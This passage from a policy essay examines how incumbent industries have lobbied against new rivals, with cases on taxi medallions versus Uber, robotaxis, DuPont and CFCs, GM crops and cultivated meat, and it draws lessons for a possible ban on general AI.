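Many real buyers were in that driver's position. Mohammed Hoque, a Queens resident who made about $30,000 a year, bought a medallion in 2014 with a loan that required him to pay $1.7 million. By 2020, more than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy. The task force blamed their debts on speculation, risky lending and weak oversight, so Uber was not the only cause of the collapse. The city had also profited from high prices. It made $855 million from medallion sales between 2002 and 2014 and promoted a 2014 auction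 under the heading "It's Better than the Stock Market", according to iNFOnews' *Panel says ‘mission-driven’ investors should help cabbies*.

In 2004, when a medallion cost about $250,000, Kay wrote that New York could no longer deregulate its cabs because doing so would wipe out the owners' savings. He was right that the city would keep its limit on the number of cabs, but the owners lost their savings anyway because the limit didn't apply to ride-hailing companies.

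### Did the limit serve riders?

Economists usually think taxi limits protect taxi owners. *Specialized Assets and Taxi Regulation*, a US Federal Trade Commission staff paper by Gallick and Sisk (1984), argues that the limits may also have helped passengers. Someone who needs a taxi immediately can't easily compare prices, and the driver can overcharge or take a longer route. Unlike local customers, visitors can't avoid a dishonest company next time.

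A fixed fare per mile removes the haggling, but drivers will then refuse trips that leave them far from their next customer and save money by neglecting their cars. The city therefore also has to make drivers accept every passenger and keep their cars in good condition.

Drivers will obey such rules only if they have something to lose. Early taxis were expensive specialised vehicles, and a driver might need a year of training. Once cheap mass-produced cars arrived, almost anyone could work the busiest hours as a taxi driver and then disappear. The medallion served as a deposit the city could take away. In Gallick and Sisk's example, a one-month suspension costs the owner of a $15,000 cab $125 in lost returns, but $542 if the owner also has a $50,000 medallion.

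Gallick and Sisk found some support in Seattle. After the city deregulated taxis, drivers at the airport refused short trips and passengers complained that fares varied. But they did not measure whether the benefits of limiting taxis exceeded the costs, and they accepted that cab associations had campaigned for the limits to enrich their own members. A city could also create a deposit without limiting the number of taxis. London required taxis to turn more tightly than ordinary cars, which made the taxis expensive and gave their owners something to lose.

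In *Taxicab Medallion Systems*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Snead (2015) reports that Milwaukee refused a new company 75 taxi permits in the late 1920s because it already had enough cabs. Months later, the city granted twice as many to the established companies.

Ride-hailing apps further weakened the case for limits. They show the fare in advance, record the route and identify the driver, and the company has a reputation to protect. Gallick and Sisk had speculated that a national taxi franchise, like a fast-food chain, might make regulation unnecessary. Something close to that franchise existed by the time medallion owners were fighting Uber.

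### The safety case against Uber

Taxi companies said that Uber and Lyft did not check drivers' criminal records properly, had gaps in their insurance and used uninspected cars. The taxi companies' national trade association paid for a campaign called "Who's Driving You?", which publicised crimes and crashes involving ride-hailing drivers.

Some of the complaints were true. In 2015 the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles said they had found 25 Uber drivers with criminal records that the company's checks had missed. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver waiting for his next customer killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco, and Uber at first denied that its insurance applied. California then required insurance for the time between rides. Groups that don't sell taxi rides have made similar complaints. Consumer Watchdog's *Uber License to Kill* (2026) argues that limiting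 Uber's liability would give it even less reason to improve its background checks.

Studies disagree on whether ride-hailing increased road deaths. The economists John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi found that fatal accidents rose by about 3% in American cities after ride-hailing arrived. Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis, who had trip data from Uber, found that ride-hailing reduced traffic deaths by about 4%, partly because fewer people drove drunk. Neither study tested the taxi companies' claim that a ride in an Uber was more dangerous than a ride in a taxi.

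The evidence on crime has the same gap. Uber counted nearly 6,000 reports of serious sexual assault on passengers and drivers in 2.3 billion US trips in 2017 and 2018. Taxi companies published no comparable figures.

Snead points out that cities can require insurance, inspections and driver's licences without limiting the number of cars. New York requires taxi and Uber drivers to hold the same licence, and applicants must give fingerprints and pass a drug test, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Worries about criminal drivers therefore can't explain why the city went on to limit ride-hailing cars as well.

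### New York, Austin and London

New York first tried to limit ride-hailing in 2015, when it had about 60,000 licensed for-hire vehicles. Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits it predicted under the limit, and the city backed down. The number of vehicles nearly doubled over the next three years. By early 2018 the apps provided 600,000 trips a day, while taxi trips had fallen from 485,000 a day in 2014 to 296,000.

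The city then stopped issuing new for-hire licences for a year and later extended the pause. This limit lasted, but it came too late to help the medallion owners. At the end of 2025 New York had 13,589 taxis and 82,225 vehicles working for Uber and Lyft. The pause may even have protected those two companies, since a new app would have to recruit drivers whose cars already had licences.

Austin adopted a safety rule that required fingerprint checks for drivers. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace it, but voters kept the rule in May 2016, by about 56% to 44%, and both companies left within days. Smaller apps that accepted the checks took over the service. A year later the Texas legislature, where Austin had only a few seats, replaced local rules with statewide ones that did not require fingerprints, and Uber and Lyft returned.

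London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, citing its background checks and its failure to report serious crimes properly. More than 850,000 people signed Uber's petition against the decision. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and a court gave it a short licence in 2018 after it changed its practices. The authority refused again in 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber fixed the problem and won another appeal in 2020. London's black-cab drivers wanted Uber gone, but the authority's refusals only made it operate more safely.

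### Why the newcomers mostly won

Uber and Lyft usually began service and argued about the law afterwards. By the time a city was ready to enforce its rules, many residents relied on the apps for rides or income. Investors covered the companies' losses, so fares could stay low while the number of customers grew.

As Olson's theory would predict, passengers had never organised against taxi limits. The apps changed that, because Uber could message every customer in a city for almost nothing, and the customers knew exactly what they would lose.

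The companies also lobbied skilfully, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from customers and how much from money. One of Uber's lobbyists in Washington, DC, told The New York Review of Books that the city "adopted our view of the world". The cases of Austin and Canada suggest that customers alone may not be enough. Canada's margarine ban returned in 1923 although people had been buying margarine legally for years.

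### Driverless taxis reach the same cities

Uber is now an incumbent itself, and its main new competitor is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week in ten American cities (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*), but it can't sell them in New York.

In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis in New York State outside New York City. She dropped the plan in February, and her spokesperson said it lacked support, including in the legislature. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents 28,000 drivers, praised the decision (Reuters, *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal*, 2026). In New York City, a test of eight Waymo cars ended on 31 March, and Zipper saw no sign that the mayor wanted to revive it (*Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi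 Hype*, 2026).

The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, was among the groups that welcomed Hochul's decision. Its president called driverless cars a threat to safety and livelihoods, and the guild backs a bill to ban them from the state, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). Uber's support for the guild doesn't prove that Uber chose this position. Uber plans to offer driverless cars on its app, which a complete ban would prevent.

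Uber spent $10.3 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, compared with Waymo's $1.1 million. But $9.1 million of Uber's money went to a group campaigning to change car insurance law (Jefferson 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*), so the totals aren't evidence that Uber paid for Waymo's defeat.

The safety argument has become harder to use against Waymo. In July 2026 a research team at Hunter College in New York reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, but retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious errors. The revised version found that Waymo had 62% fewer crashes causing injury and 87% fewer causing serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Waymo's record comes from other cities, so the figures might differ in New York. Its cars have also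 caused traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctioned during a power outage (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

Drivers' groups now talk more about jobs. The president of the Taxi Workers Alliance told Nessen that driverless cars threatened "the idea of this job at all". *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a union representing 70,000 app drivers helped persuade the governor's office to drop a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that a bill in Illinois has stalled amid similar objections. Waymo has adopted the language of safety campaigners. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes a new advocacy group, backed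 by Waymo, that presents driverless cars as a way to make traffic safer.

### What Uber wants as an incumbent

Uber gave up developing its own driverless cars in 2020 and now partners with more than two dozen companies that make them. Uber, which already has human drivers, wants laws that require a "hybrid network", meaning that any company offering driverless rides must also offer rides with human drivers on the same platform. The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules* found records of its lobbying for this in Washington, DC, and New Jersey. The New Jersey wording could prevent a company such as Waymo from running its own app, but the pending bill did not include it, according to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules*.

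Uber has argued publicly for a hybrid network. Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) describes a policy paper in which the company favours a long transition for drivers and service in areas that driverless cars don't reach. Uber has also found allies among unions, after years of opposing drivers' attempts to unionise (Sheera, *Uber Is Suddenly Sticking up for Workers' Rights Now Robotaxis Are Here*, 2026). A hybrid network might well protect jobs for a while, but it would do little to prevent crashes, and a city could protect drivers through retraining or direct payments without deciding whose app passengers use. The choice of app matters mainly to Uber, and Yandle advised people to look for details of this kind.

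Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) reports that Uber wants to stop Waymo from getting too far ahead. It also describes a New Jersey bill that would require driverless cars to have at least two kinds of sensor besides cameras. Tesla's cars use only cameras, so the bill would exclude them. Extra sensors may make the cars safer, but a competitor of Tesla would have a reason to support the rule even if they didn't.

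### Banning a product before or after people use it

In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. Rideshare drivers there have proposed limiting the number of driverless cars and requiring more data reporting, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). In New York, where Waymo has no paying passengers, its opponents can ask for a complete ban and may get one. Waymo's customers in Atlanta probably partly explain the difference, but New York also has stronger drivers' organisations, and Georgia's law already permits driverless cars.

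If a ban on general AI removed today's general agents from sale, the frontier labs could ask every customer to write to a legislator, much as Uber turned to its customers. The pressure for repeal would probably be strongest in the first months, before customers had replaced the agents with AI tools. A more capable system that no company had released would have no customers to defend it. Tool firms that wanted lasting protection would therefore do best to support a ban on systems not yet on sale.

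Safety campaigners have their own reason to want an early ban. If general AI is dangerous, even a justified ban could become impossible to pass once millions of people depend on it. The drawback of an early ban is that people who have never used a product can't easily tell what they are missing, so developers might learn to control general AI and still find few voters interested in lifting the ban. That could change if people used general AI in a country that allowed it and came to want it at home, as Waymo says thousands of New Yorkers have after trying its cars in other cities.

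## Cases where incumbents split or changed sides

The margarine, cable television and taxi cases are well known because an established industry asked for restrictions on a rival and got them for years. Such cases can't show how often threatened companies lobby. If new products threaten 100 industries, 30 ask for a ban and 10 get one, historians will write mostly about the 10. Their readers may conclude that threatened industries usually lobby and win, although 70 never asked. Blockbuster, a video-rental chain, never got a state to ban streaming, so there is no law or court case to study.

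Cases in which incumbents changed sides, disagreed or did nothing help correct for selection bias, but they aren't a random sample. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that people often cite the ozone treaty as one of the clearest examples of business influence on environmental negotiations. Such cases can suggest why companies take different positions, but not how often they take each one.

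### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that once cooled most refrigerators and propelled many aerosol sprays. In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone high in the atmosphere, where ozone blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also lobbied for a delay of two or three years, and a senior executive told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative".

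Americans had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half when the government banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. American CFC producers then had too many factories and could not raise real prices for more than a decade. In 1980 DuPont helped organise a trade association to resist further limits. DuPont soon stopped work on substitutes, after spending about $70 million on them.

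In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions", though it still saw no immediate danger. A year later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. A panel of scientists set up by NASA then reported that ozone was already declining over the Northern Hemisphere. Three weeks after the refusal, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

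Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont changed sides largely because it expected to earn more from substitutes. The two main CFCs brought in little profit. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the money and skill to make them. Customers had no reason to pay that price unless CFCs were limited worldwide. They could afford it, however. If the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $2 and a substitute cost $15, switching would raise the refrigerator's cost by less than 3%.

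Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, thinks this reverses the order of events. In a reply in Grist (2011), he says the technical advances that made substitutes practical came after the treaty, because companies feared its limits. On his account, DuPont accepted a freeze in 1986 because of the scientific evidence, and American producers "screamed bloody murder" when their own government demanded deep cuts. He traces the story that DuPont had a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article, co-written by Maxwell and based on interviews with DuPont's British competitor, ICI. The 1997 paper more cautiously credits DuPont with only limited progress.

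News coverage supports Parson's account of the state of the technology. When DuPont announced the phase-out, its officials thought substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. A promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

But DuPont could gain from a limit without a finished substitute, as long as it had a better chance than its competitors of developing one. In its 1986 statement, DuPont complained that neither customers nor regulators had provided "the needed incentives" to bring alternatives to market, and it restarted its research that year, before the treaty. The hope of selling substitutes probably made limits easier to accept, but it can't explain the sudden reversal in March 1988, because the prospects for substitutes hardly changed in three weeks.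 The scientific evidence did change, and DuPont knew this would soon bring stricter regulation. One executive wanted the company to announce first and get most of the credit.

DuPont may also have feared lawsuits, since it would have been selling a product that a panel including one of its own scientists had linked to ozone loss. But neither Maxwell and Briscoe nor Parson gives this fear a role, and a person with skin cancer would have struggled to prove that one company's CFCs had caused it. The evidence that liability motivated DuPont is therefore much weaker than the evidence for profit or science. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, considers DuPont's reasons unclear. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that neither the search for profit nor scientific consensus explains the treaty by itself.

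The public gained enormously, whatever DuPont's reasons were. US officials estimated at the time that the treaty would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits and $21 billion in costs, in 1985 dollars. Sunstein also gives a rougher worldwide estimate that it would prevent about 333,500 skin cancer deaths by 2060. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the treaty has since ended 99% of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

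### What DuPont wanted after the ban

DuPont supported limits on CFCs but opposed strict limits on its own substitutes. It planned to replace as much as 40% of CFC demand with HCFCs, which also damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs too, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990 and taxed the extra profit that producers would earn from scarce CFCs. DuPont also opposed a faster phase-out of CFCs, testifying in January 1990 that a deadline of July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. A year later, after new scientific findings and progress on its substitutes, it encouraged the government to speed up the phase-out.

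ICI had resisted limits on CFCs for longer than DuPont. It then invested mainly in HFCs, which contain no chlorine and so don't destroy ozone, and tried to persuade the British government that an early switch to them was feasible. DuPont and the French company Atochem, meanwhile, were expanding HCFC production. Falkner reports that most European governments came to favour an early end to some HCFCs, while the United States and France were more cautious. The governments' positions thus matched the investments of their largest producers, though the governments may have had other reasons too.

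If a frontier lab decided it could earn more from AI tools than from general AI, it might support a ban, as DuPont did. It would have a reason to oppose strict limits on the most autonomous tools, even if safety campaigners thought those tools were nearly as dangerous as general AI. But both the lab and the campaigners would want other countries to join the ban. DuPont warned that CFC production could move to countries outside the treaty, which would have hurt both its sales and the ozone layer.

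### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European pesticide makers may have gained from a restriction on genetically modified crops without doing much to get it. These crops can be made to resist insects or survive a weedkiller. Farmers in the United States plant them on 93% of their maize area and 96% of their soybean area, according to Allmark (2025), a thesis from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences. In the European Union they cover less than 1% of the maize area and none of the soybean area.

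The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman have argued that Europe's pesticide makers benefited from these restrictions. A farmer whose maize resists insects buys less insecticide, so a company that sells insecticide but no modified seed loses money when farmers adopt the seed. Wesseler agrees that insect-resistant crops hurt the agricultural chemical industry and benefit the companies that own the rights to the seeds. He adds that people's views on the technology often match how they would gain or lose from it. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues study resistance to the technology more broadly in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (2015).

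This logic doesn't apply to every crop or company. A crop that survives a weedkiller can increase sales of that weedkiller. Some pesticide makers also sell seeds. The German company Bayer, for example, bought Monsanto, the best-known producer of modified seeds, in 2018. Allmark reports that field trials in the European Union have fallen steeply since the 1990s and that companies have moved research to countries with looser rules. The restrictions therefore imposed costs on companies that had invested in modified crops, even if their pesticide divisions gained.

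Neither side of this argument shows that pesticide makers lobbied for the restrictions. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, profit alone isn't evidence of capture, and many European consumers and environmental groups opposed modified crops for their own reasons. At most, Graff and Zilberman's argument may explain why European companies didn't fight the restrictions harder. A tool firm could help keep general AI banned in the same way, by staying silent and leaving frontier labs to campaign for repeal alone. This silence wouldn't appear in lobbying records.

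### Cultivated meat

Companies grow cultivated meat from animal cells in tanks, without slaughtering an animal. US regulators first allowed its sale in June 2023, and Florida and Alabama banned it in 2024. Tyler Sirois, a sponsor of the Florida bill, explained that "Farming and cattle are incredibly important industries to Florida", according to an opinion piece from IFT, an association of food scientists.

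Livestock farmers disagreed about banning cultivated meat. The Daily Economy's *Florida's Faux-Meat Ban Slaughtered Free Enterprise* attributes the state's ban to the Florida Cattlemen's Association and the Florida Poultry Federation, but it is an opinion piece and so weak evidence of what those groups did. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association opposed outright bans. Its director of government affairs, Sigrid Johannes, said, "We're not afraid of competing with these products," Fortune reported in May 2024.

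The Meat Institute, whose members produce more than 95% of America's beef, pork, lamb, veal and turkey, opposed the bans in both states. It argued in a letter to Alabama's leaders, *Opposition to SB 23*, that federal law overrode the bill and that a ban would restrict consumer choice and stifle innovation. JBS, one of its largest members, was developing cultivated meat of its own.

The Meat Institute had another reason to object, since an industry that had supported a ban on one kind of meat would find it harder to oppose a ban on another. Voters in California and Massachusetts had restricted the close confinement of farm animals, and the institute compared the ban with those laws in its letter to Florida, according to Florida Politics. It argued that both kinds of law push business into other states, and warned that legislators who used food safety to justify the ban did so "at their peril".

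Farmers and ranchers in Nebraska, Wyoming and South Dakota also spoke against bills to ban cultivated meat, which legislators had presented as protection for them, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Free trade over fear* (2025). Many preferred a requirement for clear labels. Legislators in Wyoming and South Dakota voted the bans down, according to the National Law Review, but Nebraska enacted one in 2025. Legislators may therefore protect an industry more than its members ask them to. Arizona chose labels in June 2026, in a law named after a local rancher, Andy Groseta (Giddens, *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'*, 2026).

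In Italy, by contrast, the country's largest farmers' association, Coldiretti, campaigned for a ban on cultivated meat. Parliament banned its production and sale in November 2023. No company was yet allowed to sell cultivated meat in the European Union, so the ban did not remove any products from Italian shops.

Upside Foods, an American producer, sued Florida in August 2024, arguing that the state's ban on cell-cultured meat gave its farmers an unconstitutional advantage over competitors from elsewhere (Fortune, 2024). A federal appeals court has since ruled that federal meat-inspection law does not override the ban (Protein Report, *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge*, 2026), so the Meat Institute's main legal argument against such bans failed in that court.

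### A pattern to test on AI

In most of these cases, a company's position depended on whether it sold the product the rule allowed, the one the rule banned, or both.

| Company or group | Allowed product | Prohibited product | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, before 1986 | No substitute ready for sale | CFCs | Opposed new limits |
| DuPont, 1986–88 | Expected to sell substitutes | CFCs | Supported a freeze, then a phase-out |
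| Pesticide makers without modified seeds | Pesticides | None | Probably gained; little evidence of lobbying |
| JBS, through the Meat Institute | Ordinary meat | Cultivated meat, in development | Opposed bans |
| Coldiretti's farmers | Ordinary meat | None | Supported a ban |
| National Cattlemen's Beef Association | Ordinary meat | None | Opposed outright bans |

A company that sells both AI tools and general agents could gain or lose from a ban on general AI, depending on how much it earns from each. Suppose a company makes a profit of $30 million a year from tools and $40 million from agents. If a ban ended the agent business and raised the profit from tools to $50 million, the company would lose $20 million a year, so it should oppose the ban. If it had made only $10 million from agents, it would gain $10 million a year and might support the ban. Frontier labs sell both, so they could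 disagree about a ban. Expected profits matter as well as current ones, as they did for DuPont.

The National Cattlemen's Beef Association opposed bans on cultivated meat, even though its members raise cattle and would face competition from it. The association may have worried about precedent, as the Meat Institute apparently did, or opposed bans on principle. It also faced little competition yet, because hardly anyone was selling cultivated meat. Its position could change if cultivated beef became cheaper than ordinary beef. Firms that sell narrow AI tools may have similar doubts about a ban on general AI, since a legislature that has banned one kind of AI could later ban theirs. They would be more likely to support a ban once general agents were taking their customers.

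The pattern would be easiest to test on a company that changed its products, such as a tool firm that started a general-AI programme or a frontier lab that closed one. If new safety evidence appeared at about the same time, the company's motive would be hard to identify, as it was with DuPont.

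## Statistical studies and experiments on incumbent lobbying

Economists can reduce the selection problem by comparing many technologies, including ones that no industry tried to stop. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2005) did this for 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over about two centuries. They had no record of who lobbied whom, so they looked for a pattern that lobbying should produce. If lobbying slows adoption, countries whose politicians are easy to influence should be slower than others to adopt technologies that threaten an existing industry, but no slower to adopt technologies that have no serious competitor.

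### When an old industry can block a new one

Suppose a hospital pays $10 a scan for an X-ray program. A new system costs the same but does the work better, so the hospital would pay up to $15 a scan for it. If a regulation adds $8 a scan to the new system's cost, the hospital will stay with the old program, so that program's maker has a reason to lobby for the regulation. If the new system were worth $30 a scan to the hospital, the hospital would buy it anyway, and the old program's maker would gain nothing from the regulation.

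In Comin and Hobijn's model, the old firm must also pay politicians at least S + 2b(1 − β) to pass the regulation. S is the cost of getting the regulation past courts and other officials, and b is the value to a politician of one period in office, which is doubled because two periods remain. β falls below 1 if voters punish the politician for blocking the new technology. If S is 5, b is 10 and β is 0.7, the payment must be at least 11. In a country without elections, β is 1 and a payment of 5 is enough. A firm with 8 in profit at stake could therefore buy the regulation only in the country without elections.

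Comin and Hobijn assume that regulation only delays a new technology, because the technology eventually becomes cheap enough for customers to choose it anyway. An enforceable ban on general AI would be different, since customers couldn't legally buy general AI at any price. Tool firms could then profit from lobbying for a ban even if general AI were vastly better than their products, whereas in the model such a competitor would not be worth fighting.

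### What happened with 20 technologies

Comin and Hobijn compared each technology with what people had used before it. A Bessemer furnace made five tons of steel in about half an hour, while the older method took two weeks to make 50 pounds, so makers of the older steel could not compete. But the telephone was only about three times as fast as the telegraph on average across three tasks. Twelve of the technologies, including telephones, cars and steamships, had a close predecessor like this, while seven, including telegraphs and personal computers, did not. Rail freight had one only in countries with canals.

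General AI would be hard to classify because it might read X-rays only slightly better than a specialised program but do many other things that no AI tool can. Comin and Hobijn had the same difficulty with radio and television, which carried sound and pictures but were worse than newspapers at getting people to remember advertisements.

In nineteenth-century China, boat owners and officials who profited from carrying rice by canal fought the railways. Officials refused permits, and opponents blew up bridges. By 1899 China had only 829 kilometres of track. Spain had about 13 times as much, although China was 19 times as large. Spain, Portugal and Japan were almost as autocratic as China for at least part of this period, but according to Comin and Hobijn they had no navigable rivers and so no canal industry to protect. Belgium, which had many canals, and Switzerland, which had few, were both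 democratic and built railways quickly. The combination of autocracy and a threatened industry seems to have mattered, though China also differed from these countries in wealth and in its relations with foreign powers.

For the full set of technologies, Comin and Hobijn adjusted for income, schooling and electricity production. The estimates below, from the 2006 revision of their paper, show how much more each political feature, measured five years earlier, affected technologies with a close predecessor than it affected the others. The percentages apply to the technologies they measured on a logarithmic scale, which were most of them.

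| Political feature | Extra effect on use of technologies with a close predecessor | Same estimate using only changes within each country |
|---|---|---|
| One more point for democracy, on a ten-point scale | +0.13, or 14% more use | +0.05, not statistically significant |
| Military government | −1.19, or 70% less use | −0.49, not statistically significant |
| One more point for the legislature's independence, from 0 to 3 | −0.35, or 30% less use | −0.36, statistically significant |
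| One more point for effective courts, on a ten-point scale | +0.09, or 9% more use | No estimate, because the measure never changes |

Comin and Hobijn calculate that these effects amount to about half of the remaining variation in how widely countries used technologies with a close predecessor.

The best evidence that lobbying was responsible is that independent legislatures slowed the adoption of technologies that threatened an existing industry. The model predicts this because an independent legislature can grant a favour without anyone else's permission. If well-governed countries simply adopted technology faster, independent legislatures should have sped up adoption.

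### What else could explain the pattern

The democracy result is weaker than it looks, because democracies hardly adopted threatening technologies any faster. In an estimate that singles out threatening technologies, meaning those whose close predecessor was expensive to produce, one more point of democracy was associated with about 10% less use of all the other technologies. The extra effect on the threatening technologies roughly cancelled this out, leaving them with about 2% more use. Democracies mainly used the other technologies less than expected for their income, and nothing in the model explains why.

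Military governments did use the threatening technologies about half as much in the same estimate. But they make up only about 2% of the observations, and some of them were at war. They may also have had their own reasons to restrict private cars and telephones, which help people move around and organise.

Sometimes the government was itself part of the old industry. Japan's Ministry of Railways, which owned part of the rail network, planned in 1930 to control buses and trucks to protect the railways from "excessive competition". A government can slow a new technology this way without any company lobbying for it. A ministry that had built its own AI tools for tax collection or health care might similarly prefer a long ban on general AI.

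In other cases the old industry had little reason to resist. Comin and Hobijn count the fixed-line telephone as a close predecessor of the mobile phone, but telephone companies often ran mobile networks themselves. The measure of court quality is also poor, because it comes from 1980–83 and the technologies go back to the eighteenth century. The result for courts becomes statistically insignificant when they allow for similarities among observations from the same country.

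Comin and Hobijn's data provide surprisingly little support for Olson's idea that a few large producers organise more easily than many small ones. Their estimates hardly change when they count only predecessor technologies with high fixed costs, which tend to have few producers. But this is not a strong test, because the two groups of technologies overlap heavily.

### Limits on modern factories in Japan

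Comin and Hobijn also describe a restriction that older producers requested. In the 1930s a Japanese law let the government list major industries and limit how much each company produced. In 1932 the limit for cement became 55% below capacity, so a factory that could make 100,000 tons a year was allowed to make only 45,000.

An equal cut in output does more damage to a company that wants to modernise. Suppose new equipment costs $60,000 a year and saves $1 on every ton of cement. A company that makes 100,000 tons a year at full capacity would save $100,000, so the equipment is worth buying. If the limit cuts its output to 45,000 tons, it would save only $45,000 and would keep its old equipment. Some cement companies with modern machinery left the industry's cartel to expand. The cartel appealed to the government, which forced these companies to obey the limit from December 1934.

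The government added cotton to its list in December 1931, at the request of older producers with less efficient machines. From late 1935, the rules for cotton spinning imposed larger cuts on newly installed spindles than on old ones, and the largest on the newest. The Depression gave the government a public reason to reduce output. That might justify an equal cut for every company, but not larger cuts for newer spindles.

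A tool-only regime could contain a similar rule. A regulator worried about capable new systems might limit how many scans a newly approved program could read each month, without limiting older programs. The limit would make sense if new programs had more undiscovered faults, but established firms would have a reason to lobby to keep it even after inspectors had found and fixed those faults.

### Politicians on the payroll in Italy

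A company that already dominates its market can spend money on better products or on political influence. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) studies this choice using records of every private firm and local politician in Italy from 1993 to 2014. Italian local politicians can hold ordinary jobs while in office, and they help decide who gets permits and licences. The paper counts a firm as politically connected if it employed one of them.

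On average, connected firms (those employing politicians) made up only 4.5% of the firms in an industry but employed about a third of all workers, according to the working-paper version (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2018). Large firms would employ more politicians by chance, so the researchers counted politicians per 100 white-collar workers. Among the top 20 firms in each market, the leader had the most politicians by this measure and the fewest patent applications. The pattern held when the researchers weighted patents by quality, for example by how often later patents cited them.

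Employment at connected firms also grew 3 to 4 percentage points faster a year, but their productivity grew 1 to 2 points more slowly. A firm that employed a mayor or another high-ranking politician was about 24% less likely to close in a given year than an unconnected firm of similar size in the same industry.

Successful firms might simply attract ambitious employees who go into politics. To check this, the researchers looked at very close local elections, in which luck probably decided the winner. They compared firms that employed a politician from the winning side with firms that employed one from the losing side. The winners' firms then grew more, but their productivity did not. This is good evidence that political power itself helped the firms.

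It's less clear that firms used this power against competitors. New firms were slightly rarer in markets with more connected firms. A share of connected firms 10 percentage points higher went with an entry rate about 0.3 points lower, and entry rates were typically between 5% and 9%. Akcigit and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that connected firms blocked competitors. In their model, connections reduce a firm's own red tape, and newcomers suffer because they still face it. In 63% of cases, a firm first became connected when an existing employee took office, so many firms may not have planned the connection.

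Political connections were most common in industries with a lot of bureaucracy. An industry one standard deviation above average on an index of regulation had a 44% larger share of connected firms. A licensing system for AI tools could therefore encourage firms to hire people with political influence, even if none of those firms cared about general AI. Those people could then also help defend the ban.

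Microeconomic Insights' *Connecting to power* roughly estimates that political connections in Italy raised output by 1.2% by helping firms get around red tape, but reduced the present value of output by 3% by slowing innovation and the growth of better firms. These figures depend on the researchers' model and would not apply to a country with less corruption or simpler rules.

### Do mixed coalitions win more often?

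Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists implies that a safety charity and a company that sells AI tools should achieve more together than either could alone. Political scientists have tested the broader idea that lobbying coalitions succeed more often when their members represent different interests.

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, examined coalitions in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Geoff Lorenz studied bills in the US Congress and summarises the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Maraam Dwidar studied comments on proposed federal rules, according to the Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021).

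| Researcher | Sample | What counted as success | Did diversity help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | 122 coalitions on 50 issues | Getting the policy the coalition wanted | Yes on issues with many active lobbyists; on other issues diverse coalitions did worse |
| Lorenz | More than 4,700 bills, 2005–2014 | A committee taking up the bill | Yes, especially when different parties controlled parts of the government |
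| Dwidar | Nearly 350 agency rules, 2005–2015 | The agency favouring the coalition's recommendations | Yes, especially on rules that attracted little attention |

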